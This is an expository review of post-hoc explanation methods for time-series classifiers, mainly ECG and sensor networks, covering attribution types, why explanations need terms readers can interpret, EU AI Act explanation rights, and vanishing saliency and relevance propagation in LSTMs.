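# Post-hoc explanation of time-series classifiers and what makes an explanation understandable to people

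## Time-series classifiers and post-hoc explanation

A time-series classifier assigns a whole series of measurements ordered in time to one of several classes. Many of these classifiers are neural networks, and a person can't tell from their parameters, which often number in the millions, why the network assigned a particular series to a particular class. Post-hoc explanation is the attempt to explain these classifications after training, without changing the model.

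A network might give a high "abnormal" score to a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. The cardiologist who has to act on that score will ask what in the recording produced it. The cardiologist can't tell from the score alone whether the cause was a misshapen beat four seconds in, uneven gaps between beats, or signal drift from a loose electrode. The first two would be findings about the patient, but the third would mean the recording should be repeated.

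### Series, channels, time steps and classes

*How Much Temporal Modeling is Enough?* (Jafari and Jafari, 2026) uses 21,799 such recordings from PTB-XL, a public collection. Each recording has twelve leads, which show the heart's electrical activity from different angles. Each lead supplies 100 values per second, so a ten-second recording is a table of 12 rows and 1,000 columns.

In general, a time series is a matrix

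$$X \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times T}$$

with $N$ channels and $T$ time steps. A channel is one separately measured quantity and fills one row. A time step is one position in the series: column $x_t$ holds the values of all channels at that moment, and $x_{n,t}$ is a single measurement. With one channel the series is univariate, with more it is multivariate. A classifier $f$ takes the whole matrix and returns one score per class, $f_1(X), \dots, f_C(X)$.

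The scores are often probabilities that add up to one. But heart conditions can occur together (28.6% of the PTB-XL recordings carry more than one diagnosis), so Jafari and Jafari had their networks score each of 23 diagnoses separately. The classes are also very uneven, with 9,514 normal recordings and 17 of the rarest diagnosis. An explanation of a score for that diagnosis therefore describes something the network learned from fewer than 17 examples.

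The same matrix format can hold very different data. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026) collects 133 multivariate classification problems, including 65 on motion and 37 on signals from the body. In one, the accelerometer and gyroscope of a phone in a trouser pocket supply twelve channels, and the classes are activities such as jogging or climbing stairs. Another has eight signals from a car's diagnostic socket over a 300-second drive, and the classifier must detect whether the engine had a fault. A third has voltage, current and three sub-meter readings from a house in Sceaux, France, for every minute of a day, and the class is the level of power use. The original 30 problems in the collection alone range from 8 to 17,984 time steps and from 2 to 1,345 channels.

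Some channels are computed instead of recorded by a sensor. In the rehabilitation data from *A Standardized Benchmark for Skeleton-Based Rehabilitation Assessment Using Deep Learning* (Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues, 2025), software extracts the positions of a person's joints from camera images. Each of the 22 joints has three coordinates, which gives 66 channels. The task is to judge whether the person did an exercise, such as a squat, correctly.

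### How the networks read a series

A recurrent network processes the series from the first time step to the last, applying the same weights at every step. At step $t$ it combines the new measurements $x_t$ with its hidden state $h_{t-1}$, a list of numbers that summarises what came before, to produce the new hidden state $h_t$. A simple design computes the class scores from the last hidden state. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes this basic form and its best-known refinement, long short-term memory (LSTM), whose gates control what the memory keeps, adds and outputs. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) also processes the series from end to start. Explanation is awkward because many updates can separate a measurement from the score. In a network that reads the ECG step by step, a measurement at second four passes through 600 more updates before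 it reaches the score.

Convolutional networks slide short filters along the series and carry no state. Each filter responds strongly wherever the signal resembles the pattern in its weights. The first layer in Jafari and Jafari's network has 64 filters, each 15 time steps (0.15 seconds) long. This is a little longer than the usual width of the spike that marks a contraction of the heart's main chambers. Later layers combine these responses over longer stretches of the series.

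Transformers link every position directly to every other. Their attention mechanism computes a weight for each pair of positions and uses these weights to combine information. Attention alone does not account for order, so designers add the position to the input. In the standard form, the amount of computation grows with the square of the length. If every time step is a position, ten seconds of ECG at 100 values per second give a million pairs, and eight hours give more than eight trillion.

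Many networks mix these designs. In Jafari and Jafari's hybrids, convolutional layers first compress 1,000 time steps to 125 positions, each of which draws on about half a second of signal. An LSTM then reads those positions in order, so its steps no longer match the time steps of the recording.

### Which models lead now, and where recurrent ones remain

Recurrent networks do not lead general time-series classification in 2026. On multivariate data, the leading model is still HIVE-COTE 2.0, a 2021 ensemble of four kinds of classifier, which use interval statistics, symbolic "words", convolutional responses and characteristic shapes, respectively. It ranked first when Middlehurst and colleagues ran 17 classifiers and obtained complete results on 74 datasets, although its lead over several others was not statistically significant.

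Cüppers and Vreeken (2026), in *In-Context Time Series Classification with Random Convolutional Features*, passed the responses of random, untrained filters to a transformer that other researchers had pre-trained on tables of data. Over 112 univariate datasets, this combination had the best average rank and effectively tied with HIVE-COTE 2.0 on mean accuracy, with a lead of 0.001. Over 71 multivariate datasets, it was slightly behind HIVE-COTE 2.0, at 0.795 against 0.805.

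The other current direction is the foundation model, a network trained once on a large body of data and reused for many tasks. Most foundation models for time series are transformers. Feofanov, Tai and colleagues (2026) report in *Turning TS2Vec into a Foundation Model for Time Series Classification* that the best of these, MantisV2, averages 83.6% accuracy on 128 univariate datasets. Their own small convolutional network reached 83.3%, so high accuracy does not seem to depend on attention.

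Middlehurst and colleagues also counted peer-reviewed papers that proposed new methods for multivariate classification and used the older 30-dataset archive. Of the 54 papers in 2025, 16 proposed transformers, 12 proposed foundation models and one proposed a recurrent network. The count probably understates the use of recurrent layers, because each paper got only one label and a hybrid could be counted as another type.

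Recurrent layers are easiest to find in models for heart recordings. *A Lightweight CNN-Attention-BiLSTM Architecture for Multi-Class Arrhythmia Classification* (2025) combines convolution, attention and a BiLSTM for clinical and wearable ECGs. It is doubtful that recurrent layers help on short recordings. Jafari and Jafari measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a model scores a random recording with a diagnosis above a random one without it. Their convolutional network reached 0.920 both with and without a BiLSTM, and the deepest recurrent stack reached 0.908. They still recommend the BiLSTM because of small gains in other measures. In tests for a wearable heart patch, *On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming* (2025) reports a higher mean performance for a convolutional network than for an LSTM or a transformer with the same number of parameters.

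The evidence for recurrence is stronger on long recordings. Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues (2025), in *BenchECG and xECG*, trained a foundation model based on xLSTM, a newer form of LSTM that can be trained in parallel. It reached an AUROC of 0.932 for detecting pauses in breathing from overnight ECGs, compared with 0.702 for the best rival foundation model. The rivals could process only ten seconds at a time, so the gap reflects input length as well as architecture. On the ten-second recordings of PTB-XL, all the foundation models scored within 0.008 of one another.

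State-space models, a related family, also pass a state from step to step, but the update is mostly linear. *MambaSL* (Jung and Kim, 2026) compared a single-layer state-space model with 20 other models on 30 multivariate datasets. The single-layer model had the best average accuracy, 1.4 percentage points above the next best, and its advantage was significant over every competitor except HIVE-COTE 2.0. Accuracy fell under a stricter protocol that guards against leakage of test data. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) found that a state-space model with 3.8 million parameters led in five of seven categories of ECG task, ahead of transformers with around 90 million parameters. The state-space model was pre-trained on 10.7 million recordings and two of the transformers on only 174,000, so the models differ in more than size and architecture.

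An explanation method that relies on the inner workings of an LSTM therefore applies to few of the newest general classifiers. But such a method addresses how to trace a score back through a state that the model has rewritten many times, and this problem is relevant again with xLSTM and state-space models.

### Explaining a finished model

In *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022) define a post-hoc explainer as a function $g$ that takes a trained classifier $f$ and a dataset. The explainer is separate from $f$ and does not change its structure. They use the term ante-hoc for the alternative, a model that people can read directly. In a small decision tree, for example, $f$ and $g$ are the same, because the path through the tree is both the computation and the explanation. A separate $g$ can be wrong about $f$, which is one source of the dispute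 over whether high-stakes decisions should rest on post-hoc explanations.

For convolutional networks, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* (Rojat, Puget and colleagues, 2021) reviewed only post-hoc methods, all of which came to time series from image recognition. The methods it reviewed for recurrent networks were ante-hoc.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one series, and the cardiologist needs one to understand why the model classified a particular recording as it did. A global explanation describes the model's logic for any input. An engineer who wants to know whether a network relies on one lead in general, or a regulator deciding on approval, needs a global one. Averaging many local explanations can produce a global explanation for leads, since lead 3 is the same lead in every patient. It usually fails for time steps, because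 an abnormal beat can fall at second two in one recording and at second seven in the next, and the average spreads its importance over the whole ten seconds.

### Outputs or gradients

Where an explainer can be used depends on how much access to the model it requires. Black-box methods, which Theissler and colleagues call model-agnostic, require only the model's outputs. They feed altered copies of the series to the classifier and record how the scores change. LIME, a widely used method, then fits a simple model to those scores to approximate the classifier's behaviour near that series. Methods like these work on a commercial device whose internals are hidden, as long as it accepts new inputs.

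Gradient methods need access to the network's internal computation. They calculate

$$\frac{\partial f_c(X)}{\partial x_{n,t}},$$

the rate at which the score for class $c$ changes when one measurement changes slightly. Zhao and colleagues give two simple ways to turn this into an attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One takes the size of the gradient. The other multiplies the gradient by the measurement itself.

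Gradients take little computation. For the ten-second ECG, one forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for all 12,000 measurements, whereas a black-box method that alters one measurement at a time has to run the classifier 12,000 more times. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. If the score for "abnormal" is already close to its maximum, the gradient at a decisive beat can be near zero, even though deleting the beat would change the class.

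Some classifiers have no useful gradient. HIVE-COTE 2.0, the strongest multivariate classifier in Middlehurst and colleagues' comparison, contains ensembles of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps, so only black-box methods can explain it as a whole. Some explanation methods also require a particular architecture. Class activation mapping, which highlights the stretches of a series that a convolutional network weighs most for a class, requires an averaging layer after the convolutions, as Rojat and colleagues point out, and a network without one has to be rebuilt first.

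### Time points, subsequences and instances

Theissler and colleagues sort the methods by what the explanation refers to. Applied to the ECG, their division looks like this:

| Kind of explanation | What it refers to | A possible answer for the ECG | Examples of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-point based | Single measurements or time steps | The values from 4.1 to 4.3 seconds on one lead raised the score most | Attributions, attention weights |
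| Subsequence based | A stretch of the series or a recurring shape | The recording contains this wide spike, which is typical of the class | Shapelets (short shapes that set one class apart) |
| Instance based | A whole series | The recording resembles this other abnormal one, or: with a narrower fourth beat the network would have called it normal | Prototypes (typical series of a class), counterfactuals (similar series that the model puts in another class) |

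The division does not depend on an explanation's scope or on the method's access to the classifier. A counterfactual is a local explanation, and a method can search for one using the classifier's gradients or only its outputs. A prototype can represent a whole class, so it can be part of a global explanation.

Some explanations fit the table less well than others. A frequency band runs through the entire recording, with no start or end, but it is only one component of the signal and not a series to compare with the patient's. A written rule may combine a shape, a duration and a threshold on one channel in the same sentence.

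## Why an explanation needs terms its reader understands

An explanation may refer to single measurements, shapes or whole recordings, but it is useful only if the reader knows what these mean. For example, "The reading at 4.13 seconds on lead 3 raised the score" could accurately describe an ECG classifier without helping a cardiologist understand its output.

### Interpretation, explanation and the argument from readability

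In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) distinguish interpretation from explanation. An interpretation maps an abstract notion from a model, such as a predicted class, into "a domain that the human can make sense of". An explanation is the set of features in that domain that contributed to the model's decision on one example. By these definitions, scores for features that people cannot understand are not an explanation, however exact the scores are.

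Their examples of readable domains are images and texts. Their unreadable examples are inputs with undocumented features, such as sequences of unknown symbols, and the abstract vector spaces in which networks represent words. Sensor data fit neither group neatly. An accelerometer's readings have a known unit, axis and sampling rate, but few people can look at 500 of them and tell that they came from someone climbing stairs.

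Meng (2024), in *Advancing Explainability in Multivariate Time Series Classification through Generative Models*, suggests that this is a key reason why research on explanation has neglected time series. A column in a table usually has a definite physical meaning, people understand words easily, and pixels often show recognisable objects. The meaning of one value in a time series is less apparent. Combined with the definitions above, this observation gives a short argument:

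1. An explanation works only if its reader can interpret its terms.
2. Single sensor readings are seldom terms that a reader can interpret.
3. An explanation that only scores readings therefore leaves the interpreting to the reader.

Some sensor readings are clear on their own. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (Kundu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews explanations for smart homes that refer to motion, door and appliance sensors, and anyone can understand "the fridge door opened at 8:02". The argument applies to signals whose meaning lies in a pattern across many readings, such as heartbeats, movement and machine vibration.

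### Highlighted pixels, words and readings

A single pixel means no more to a viewer than a single sensor reading, but viewers recognise the objects in an image without effort or training. Montavon and colleagues illustrate their definition with a photograph that a network classifies as "boat". A heatmap colours the pixels that supported the decision. If the colour covers the hull, a viewer sees at once that the network used the boat and not the water around it. This recognition turns thousands of pixel scores into an explanation. Text needs even less interpretation, because a highlighted word already has a meaning.

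A heatmap of an image can also be very coarse and remain readable. Montavon and colleagues describe an analysis that summed the pixel scores inside a box around the object and compared the total with that for the rest of the picture, to measure how far the network relied on the object and how far on its surroundings. Almost anyone can draw a box around a boat, but marking where each wave of a heartbeat begins and ends takes training. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested an explanation method on ECG data in which cardiologists had marked the waves. The two industrial-sensor datasets in the same tests had no marked regions.

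The attribution methods for time series that were adapted from image recognition make sense when people can read the input. With sensor data, these methods still produce a coloured picture, called a saliency map, but the viewer may not recognise anything in the coloured regions.

### A heartbeat and a walk

A normal heartbeat appears on an ECG as a sequence of waves. The small P-wave marks the activation of the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The QRS complex, a tall, narrow spike, comes next and marks the activation of the ventricles, the main pumping chambers. The T-wave marks the ventricles' recovery. Menadjiev and colleagues describe a cardiologist who reads these regions in order and attaches a clinical meaning to each. For example, cardiologists recognise left-ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the left ventricle, chiefly from the voltage of the QRS complex.

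Menadjiev and colleagues then pick two samples from one real beat that have the same amplitude, +1.04, but lie in different regions. Suppose one belongs to the QRS complex, when the ventricles activate, and the other to the T-wave, when they recover. The value 1.04 does not show which is which. Menadjiev and colleagues conclude that a view by time steps cannot separate the two samples. This is true of a list of values and scores but too strong for a saliency map, since a cardiologist can see on the trace which wave each sample lies in. The cardiologist still has to identify the wave, because the map does not label it.

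Even after the cardiologist has found the right wave, the scores don't show what the network responded to. At 100 readings per second, a normal QRS complex takes up about ten time steps. If all ten have high scores, the network may have responded to the height of the spike, its width, a notch in its shape or its distance from the previous spike. These differences matter to a doctor because a wide spike suggests that the electrical signal is spreading slowly through the ventricles, while uneven distances between spikes point to a disturbance of rhythm.

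An accelerometer trace of someone walking is harder to read than an ECG. A phone in a trouser pocket records acceleration along three axes fixed to the phone. Each step produces a peak, but the axis that shows it depends on how the phone lies in the pocket, and gravity adds a steady amount to whichever axis points up or down. A reading of 12 metres per second squared on one axis might come from a heel hitting the ground or from a phone that has slipped sideways. The named parts of walking, such as heel strike and swing, do not stand out in this trace as the waves do in an ECG.

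Kundu and colleagues describe the signals used in activity recognition as noisy, strongly correlated and only indirectly related to the names of activities, unlike images and text, which people can inspect directly. Di Martino and Delmastro (2022), in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, note that some time series are so unintuitive that even domain experts may struggle to understand the parts that a method marks as most relevant. This is a general remark about time series, not a finding about gait, but it probably applies to pocket accelerometers too.

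Some explanations contain no terms the reader can understand. In one study that Kundu and colleagues review, researchers computed attributions for a network that combines convolutional layers with an LSTM and recognises activities from accelerometer data. They found that "features 0-4" dominated the predictions. A reader who doesn't know which quantities these numbers stand for can understand them no better than the unknown symbols in Montavon and colleagues' example.

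### Objections to the argument

Some experts read raw traces well and do so every day. Cardiologists can diagnose patients from an ECG, so it seems odd to claim that ECG readings are not terms people can interpret.

The best reply to the objection is that cardiologists interpret waves, intervals and their proportions, not individual readings, and the diagnostic criteria use the same terms. Menadjiev and colleagues mention voltage limits for hypertrophy that differ between the sexes and normal intervals that shift with age. They use the cardiologist as an illustration and did not observe one at work, but the criteria support their account. The skill of experts is therefore evidence for explaining in larger units. The objection does show that a coloured trace may be enough for some readers, because a cardiologist can quickly do much of the interpretation that a saliency map leaves to the reader.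 The engineer who built the classifier often can't, yet Meng recommends attributions particularly to model builders without a medical background, who may have the most trouble reading the trace.

Another objection is that readers can learn an unfamiliar display. Cardiologists had to learn to read ECGs, and with practice people might come to read scores over sensor readings just as fluently.

People can learn to read a display only if its marks consistently stand for the same things. They can learn to recognise the QRS complex in an ECG because the same event produces it in every normal beat. Attributions are less regular. Kundu and colleagues describe simple gradient maps as sensitive to noise, and report studies in which the features that an explanation method picked out varied from case to case when the sensors were strongly correlated. In *XAIVIER the Savior*, Šimić, Partl and Sabol show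 two attribution methods that mark different time steps of the same series as important for the same prediction. Someone who had practised with one of these methods could not simply apply that skill to the other, and practice alone would not show them which to believe. Training also takes time, which a developer may have but a patient who receives one explanation does not.

Whether a term is readable depends on the reader's training as well as on the signal, so the claim that an explanation needs readable terms has to specify the reader. Only experiments with people can show how much practice helps.

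The third objection, which is harder to answer, is that the readable terms may not be the ones the model uses. Nothing in an ECG network's training makes it respond to P-waves or T-waves as such. It may have learned to respond to a faint ripple that runs through the whole beat, perhaps because one hospital's recorder produces the ripple and that hospital treats the sickest patients. An explanation that can refer only to waves cannot mention the ripple, and may attribute the ripple's effect to the waves it overlaps. That explanation would be easy to read but wrong, and it might be more dangerous than a confusing saliency map because the reader would have less reason to doubt it.

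One reply is to measure how much the readable terms leave out. Menadjiev and colleagues describe each region of the signal by a few named features, such as its level, trend and peak, and rebuild the signal from these features. They then compare the classifier's scores for the original and the rebuilt signals:

$$\rho = f_c(X) - v_{\text{all}}$$

Here $f_c(X)$ is the class score before its conversion into a probability, and $v_{\text{all}}$ is the average score for signals rebuilt with all the named features at their observed values. The residual $\rho$ is the difference between the two, the part of the score that the named features do not reproduce. For example, if the original beat scores 2.0 and its rebuilt versions average 1.4, the residual is 0.6. Menadjiev and colleagues always report this number. They can also add an item for each region that restores what its named features leave out,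 so that the contributions account for the whole score.

This makes the gap visible, which is better than ignoring it, but does not close it. A cardiologist cannot act on an item called "residual". A large residual is also ambiguous because, as Menadjiev and colleagues note, it can mean that the rebuilt signals do not resemble real ones. A small residual only shows that, for this beat, signals rebuilt from the readable features get about the same score as the original. The network may still compute that score from something that merely accompanies those features. For example, taller spikes are usually steeper, so a spike rebuilt to the right height would tend to have about the right steepness too.

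Researchers do not yet know whether readable terms can accurately describe what these networks compute, or whether readers must sometimes choose between an explanation they can follow and an accurate one. This problem applies to all methods that explain in segments, shapes, frequencies or concepts.

### Who asks for explanations, and for what

Readability depends on the reader, so the choice of terms depends on who wants the explanation and why. Surveys of the field distinguish between developers, people who use a model's output to make decisions, managers, regulators and the people affected by those decisions.

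Developers are the group whose requirements Šimić and colleagues set out to establish. They reviewed the literature and then surveyed 20 machine-learning experts from an AI research institute, in preparation for a tool that explains time-series classifiers. They arrived at five requirements:

- **Model improvement:** the tool should help its users to debug a faulty model or to improve a good one.
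- **Model verification:** users should be able to check predictions, for instance by confirming that the model relies on characteristics that seem plausible to people.
- **Effectiveness and efficiency:** users should reach the result they want with less effort.
- **Informativeness and understandability:** explanations should be understandable and concise, without overwhelming the user.
- **Faithfulness:** the methods should work reliably, so that users can trust the explanations.

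The survey was part of a workshop on explainable AI, so its participants were probably more interested in explanations than most developers. They wanted explanations to be both understandable and faithful, but if a model does not use readable terms, an explanation can have one of these qualities without the other. The tool, XAIVIER, displays attributions as a heatmap over the time steps, so a developer who uses it to check whether a model's behaviour is plausible must still be able to read the trace.

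For some technical questions, the name of a channel is all the explanation a developer needs. Kundu and colleagues describe a study of people who worked alongside robots in agriculture and wore motion sensors on several parts of the body. Attributions showed that a magnetometer on the torso, which measures magnetic fields and so helps to track orientation, had the dominant role. The researchers used this analysis to help decide where to place sensors. The term "torso magnetometer" works well for that purpose, but it would mean little to the worker wearing the device.

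According to Di Martino and Delmastro, clinicians need explanations to trust a system, and can also validate it by comparing its reasoning with medical evidence. That comparison requires explanations in medical terms, because medical guidelines don't refer to numbered time steps. In activity recognition, Kundu and colleagues report that scores for individual features help developers diagnose errors and find misleading correlations in the data, whereas clinicians, caregivers and system operators need explanations closer to the meaning of the activity, so that they can judge whether the model is consistent with what they know.

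Meng uses an example, not a survey, to discuss plant operators. A classifier receives 48 hours of readings from four sensors on a machine and predicts whether the machine will fail. The useful questions are why it predicts a failure and under what conditions it would not. One possible answer is that the classifier would not have predicted a failure if the vibration had stayed lower. "Vibration" and "lower" are terms an operator can use. But the answer describes the classifier rather than the machine, so the operator still has to find out what is causing the vibration and whether reducing it would prevent the failure.

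Di Martino and Delmastro say that people whose activity or health a system monitors need interpretable, personalised explanations. For smart homes, Kundu and colleagues mention descriptions in ordinary language and visual reconstructions of what happened. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that without explanations, consumers cannot challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions on issues such as credit, insurance and jobs. To challenge a decision, a person needs an explanation of the signal and also needs to know what part the classifier's output played in the decision.

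### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act entitles some of these readers to an explanation but does not prescribe its technical form. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which shows the Act as amended in July 2026, high-risk AI systems must be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I, which include the law on medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a separate right for individuals to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role in a decision and the main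 elements of that decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers only Annex III systems, so it does not cover an ECG classifier that is high-risk solely as a medical device. It also excludes safety components in critical infrastructure, which the law firm Steptoe lists as digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, and the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how far people can rely on the right before then.

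## Attribution through the memory of a recurrent network

How well a method can trace a recurrent network's score to an early measurement depends on how much of that measurement remains in the network's final memory and whether the method can detect it. In an LSTM, both depend largely on the forget gate.

### What the gates do

Besides its hidden state $h_t$, an LSTM carries a second list of numbers from step to step, the memory $c_t$. In the form that Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) analyse in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, the update is

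$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) && \text{(candidate)}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t && \text{(memory)}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{(hidden state)}
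\end{aligned}
$$

The network learns the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the constants $b$ during training. The function $\sigma$ returns values between 0 and 1, and $\tanh$ returns values between −1 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means that two lists are multiplied entry by entry, so each entry of the memory has its own gate values.

The candidate $\tilde c_t$ is new content that could go into the memory. The input gate sets how much of this content the network adds, and the forget gate sets how much of each old memory entry it keeps, from none at 0 to all at 1. The output gate sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state, from which the network computes its class scores.

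### How a gradient fades

Gradient saliency uses the size of the gradient as the attribution. Here $S$ is the class score, since the letter $f$ now stands for the forget gate. If the network computes $S$ from the last hidden state, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T}\left(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}\right)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

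Only the product in the middle depends on how far step $t$ lies from the end. Ismail and colleagues expand one of its factors and find several terms that contain a matrix $U$. They assume that repeated multiplication by these matrices shrinks those terms towards zero, which leaves

$$\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}} \approx o_k \odot \left(1-\tanh^2(c_k)\right) \odot f_k.$$

Every part of this expression is at most 1, so the product shrinks as the number of steps grows.

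The approximation exaggerates the loss, because it sends everything through the hidden state. The memory also passes directly from one step to the next, and on that route the output gate and the slope of $\tanh$ enter only once, at the last step. The part that accumulates is the product of the forget gates, $\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k$. If the gate has the same value at every step, the fraction of the gradient that survives is easy to calculate:

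| Forget gate | After 50 steps | After 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | less than $10^{-27}$ |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.002 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

A forget gate of 0.99 keeps 99% of the network's memory at each step. Over 600 steps the losses compound, so the ECG beat at second four, 600 steps before the end, would have about a four-hundredth of the gradient of an equally important final beat.

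### A test with a known answer

Ismail and colleagues tested gradient saliency on artificial data in which they knew which values mattered. Each series had 100 channels and 100 time steps of random noise. Within a box covering some of the channels and time steps, they added 1 to every value for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They trained networks on series with the box early (steps 0 to 30), in the middle (30 to 70) or late (70 to 100), and measured how much each saliency map overlapped with the box. The table gives the overlap, with the network's accuracy in brackets.

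| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.000 (50.7%) | 0.000 (53.2%) | 0.013 (100%) |
| LSTM with max pooling | 0.002 (99.9%) | 0.001 (100%) | 0.002 (100%) |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |

The middle box provides the clearest evidence against the maps. The LSTM classified 98.6% of the series correctly, which it could do only by using the box, yet its map had an overlap of 0.000. The early box provides much weaker evidence because the LSTM's accuracy in that case was 53.4%, which is close to guessing. That LSTM had hardly learned to use the box, so a map that left it out may have been right.

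A network can use a box whose gradient has faded, probably because a faint trace is enough. The box shifts many values in the same direction for 40 steps, and the memory can add up these shifts. After the decay, the total can still have the right sign even though the gradient for any single value is tiny.

The overlap scores are useful mainly for comparing networks. They compare the map with the absolute values of the whole series, including the noise, so even a map that marked the box exactly would score well below 1. A second measure is the distance from a perfect map, scaled so that a perfect map scores 0 and a blank map scores 1. With the middle box, the LSTM's map scored 1.003, slightly worse than a blank map.

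A map can fail for reasons other than fading. Max pooling passes on the highest value each hidden unit reaches at any step, which gives the gradient a short route to early steps. The network with max pooling was almost perfectly accurate wherever the box was, but the overlap between its map and the box never exceeded 0.002, even with the late box. The map may have failed because the gradient reaches only the few steps at which some unit peaks.

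Ismail and colleagues also used real recordings of brain activity from people who performed a task in a scanner and then rested. Networks trained only on the rest periods could not tell the tasks apart, so those periods held no useful information. Yet more than 70% of the values in the top tenth of the LSTM's map came from rest. Deleting that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%, while deleting the values that a different network's map ranked highest lowered it by 6%, so the LSTM's own map had missed measurements that the LSTM relied on.

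### Changing the network to improve the map

The different network was an LSTM with input-cell attention, the remedy that Ismail and colleagues propose. At step $t$, an ordinary LSTM receives only $x_t$. The modified cell receives a summary of all the measurements so far, $X_t = [x_1, \dots, x_t]$:

$$A_t = \operatorname{softmax}\left(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^{\top})\right), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t.$$

Each row of $A_t$ contains one weight per time step, and these weights add up to 1. The matrix $M_t$ then replaces $x_t$ in the gate equations. Because the last cell has direct access to the first measurement, the gradient no longer has to pass through every forget gate in between. The maps improved for all three boxes, but the distance from a perfect map was still 0.891 for the middle box.

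*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated the box test and found the same bias towards late steps in an ordinary LSTM. It removed the bias by changing the training procedure instead of the cell. A 2020 benchmark extended such tests to more networks and attribution methods.

Both remedies require redesigning or retraining the network, so neither is post-hoc. A hospital cannot use the new network's map to find out why its existing LSTM flagged a recording, because the new network may have learned to use other parts of the signal.

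### When the memory keeps its contents

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) describes the LSTM as almost the opposite of a network with vanishing gradients. If the forget gate stays at 1, the memory adds up what each step contributes. During training, an error at the end of the series then reaches every step at the same strength, so the first measurement can receive as much credit as the last, whereas older recurrent networks give recent inputs more credit. This argument is about training, but it also applies to saliency because both use gradients that travel back along the same path.

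The two accounts agree on the mathematics but assume different gate values. Credit is spread evenly across the series only if the forget gates are so close to 1 that their product over the whole series is still near 1. This condition is much harder to meet for a recording of 1,000 steps than for a sentence of 20 words. The fading that Ismail and colleagues describe occurs whenever the product becomes small.

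A single trained LSTM can keep some information much longer than other information, because each entry of its memory has its own forget gate. One entry might keep a slow trend for the entire recording while another is cleared after every heartbeat. Anyone with access to the network can check how much of an entry is kept between two time steps by recording its forget gate values for a particular series and multiplying them over those steps.

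### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the class score, whereas gradients measure how sensitive the score is to small changes in the input. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) introduces the idea with the example of a woman who has two part-time jobs. If one job pays 300 a week and the other 100, three quarters of her income comes from the first. LRP starts with the class score and repeats this calculation backwards through the network until every measurement has a share, called its relevance.

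LRP is designed to conserve relevance, meaning that each unit should pass back as much relevance as it received. If every unit does this, the relevances of all the measurements add up to the score. In practice, some relevance goes to the constants $b$, which have no inputs to pass it on to.

Most of an LSTM's calculations are weighted sums, $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$. The epsilon rule divides the relevance $R_j$ of such a sum in proportion to its terms:

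$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

The small number $\epsilon$ matters when terms nearly cancel. Suppose a sum consists of 3 and −2.9 and has a relevance of 1. Without $\epsilon$, dividing by the sum, 0.1, gives the two terms shares of 30 and −29. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the shares are 15 and −14.5. They are smaller, but they add up to only 0.5, so half the relevance is lost.

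An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, and it is less clear how to divide credit for a product. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, give all of a product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They reason that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so it gets little relevance from the next layer.

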